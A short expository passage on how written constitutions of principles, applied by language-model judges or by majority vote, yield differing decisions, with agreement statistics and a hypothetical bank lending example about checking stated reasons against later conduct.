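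Even a single constitution can lead to different decisions if it has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. Clifford and colleagues applied each constitution in two ways, by giving it to a language model as a judge and by taking a majority vote of its principles. The two methods agreed on 73% of choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rewriting vague principles raised agreement to 78%. Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both thought that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time, compared with about 81% for two runs of the same model. A bank that told a program to "treat groups equally and avoid defaults" would leave a similar gap, because the instruction doesn't specify how many extra defaults to accept for the sake of equality.

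A constitution extracted from choices is another guess about what explains them, whereas a reason the decision-maker gives is new evidence. That evidence is inconclusive because people can misdescribe their own aims, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's accounts of their values changed with the order of the questions. But an observer can check a stated reason against later conduct. If the bank's manual required equal approval rates and the bank approved only 380 people in Group 0 after the base rate fell, the observer would have to ask whether the manual was out of date or the bank had failed to follow it.
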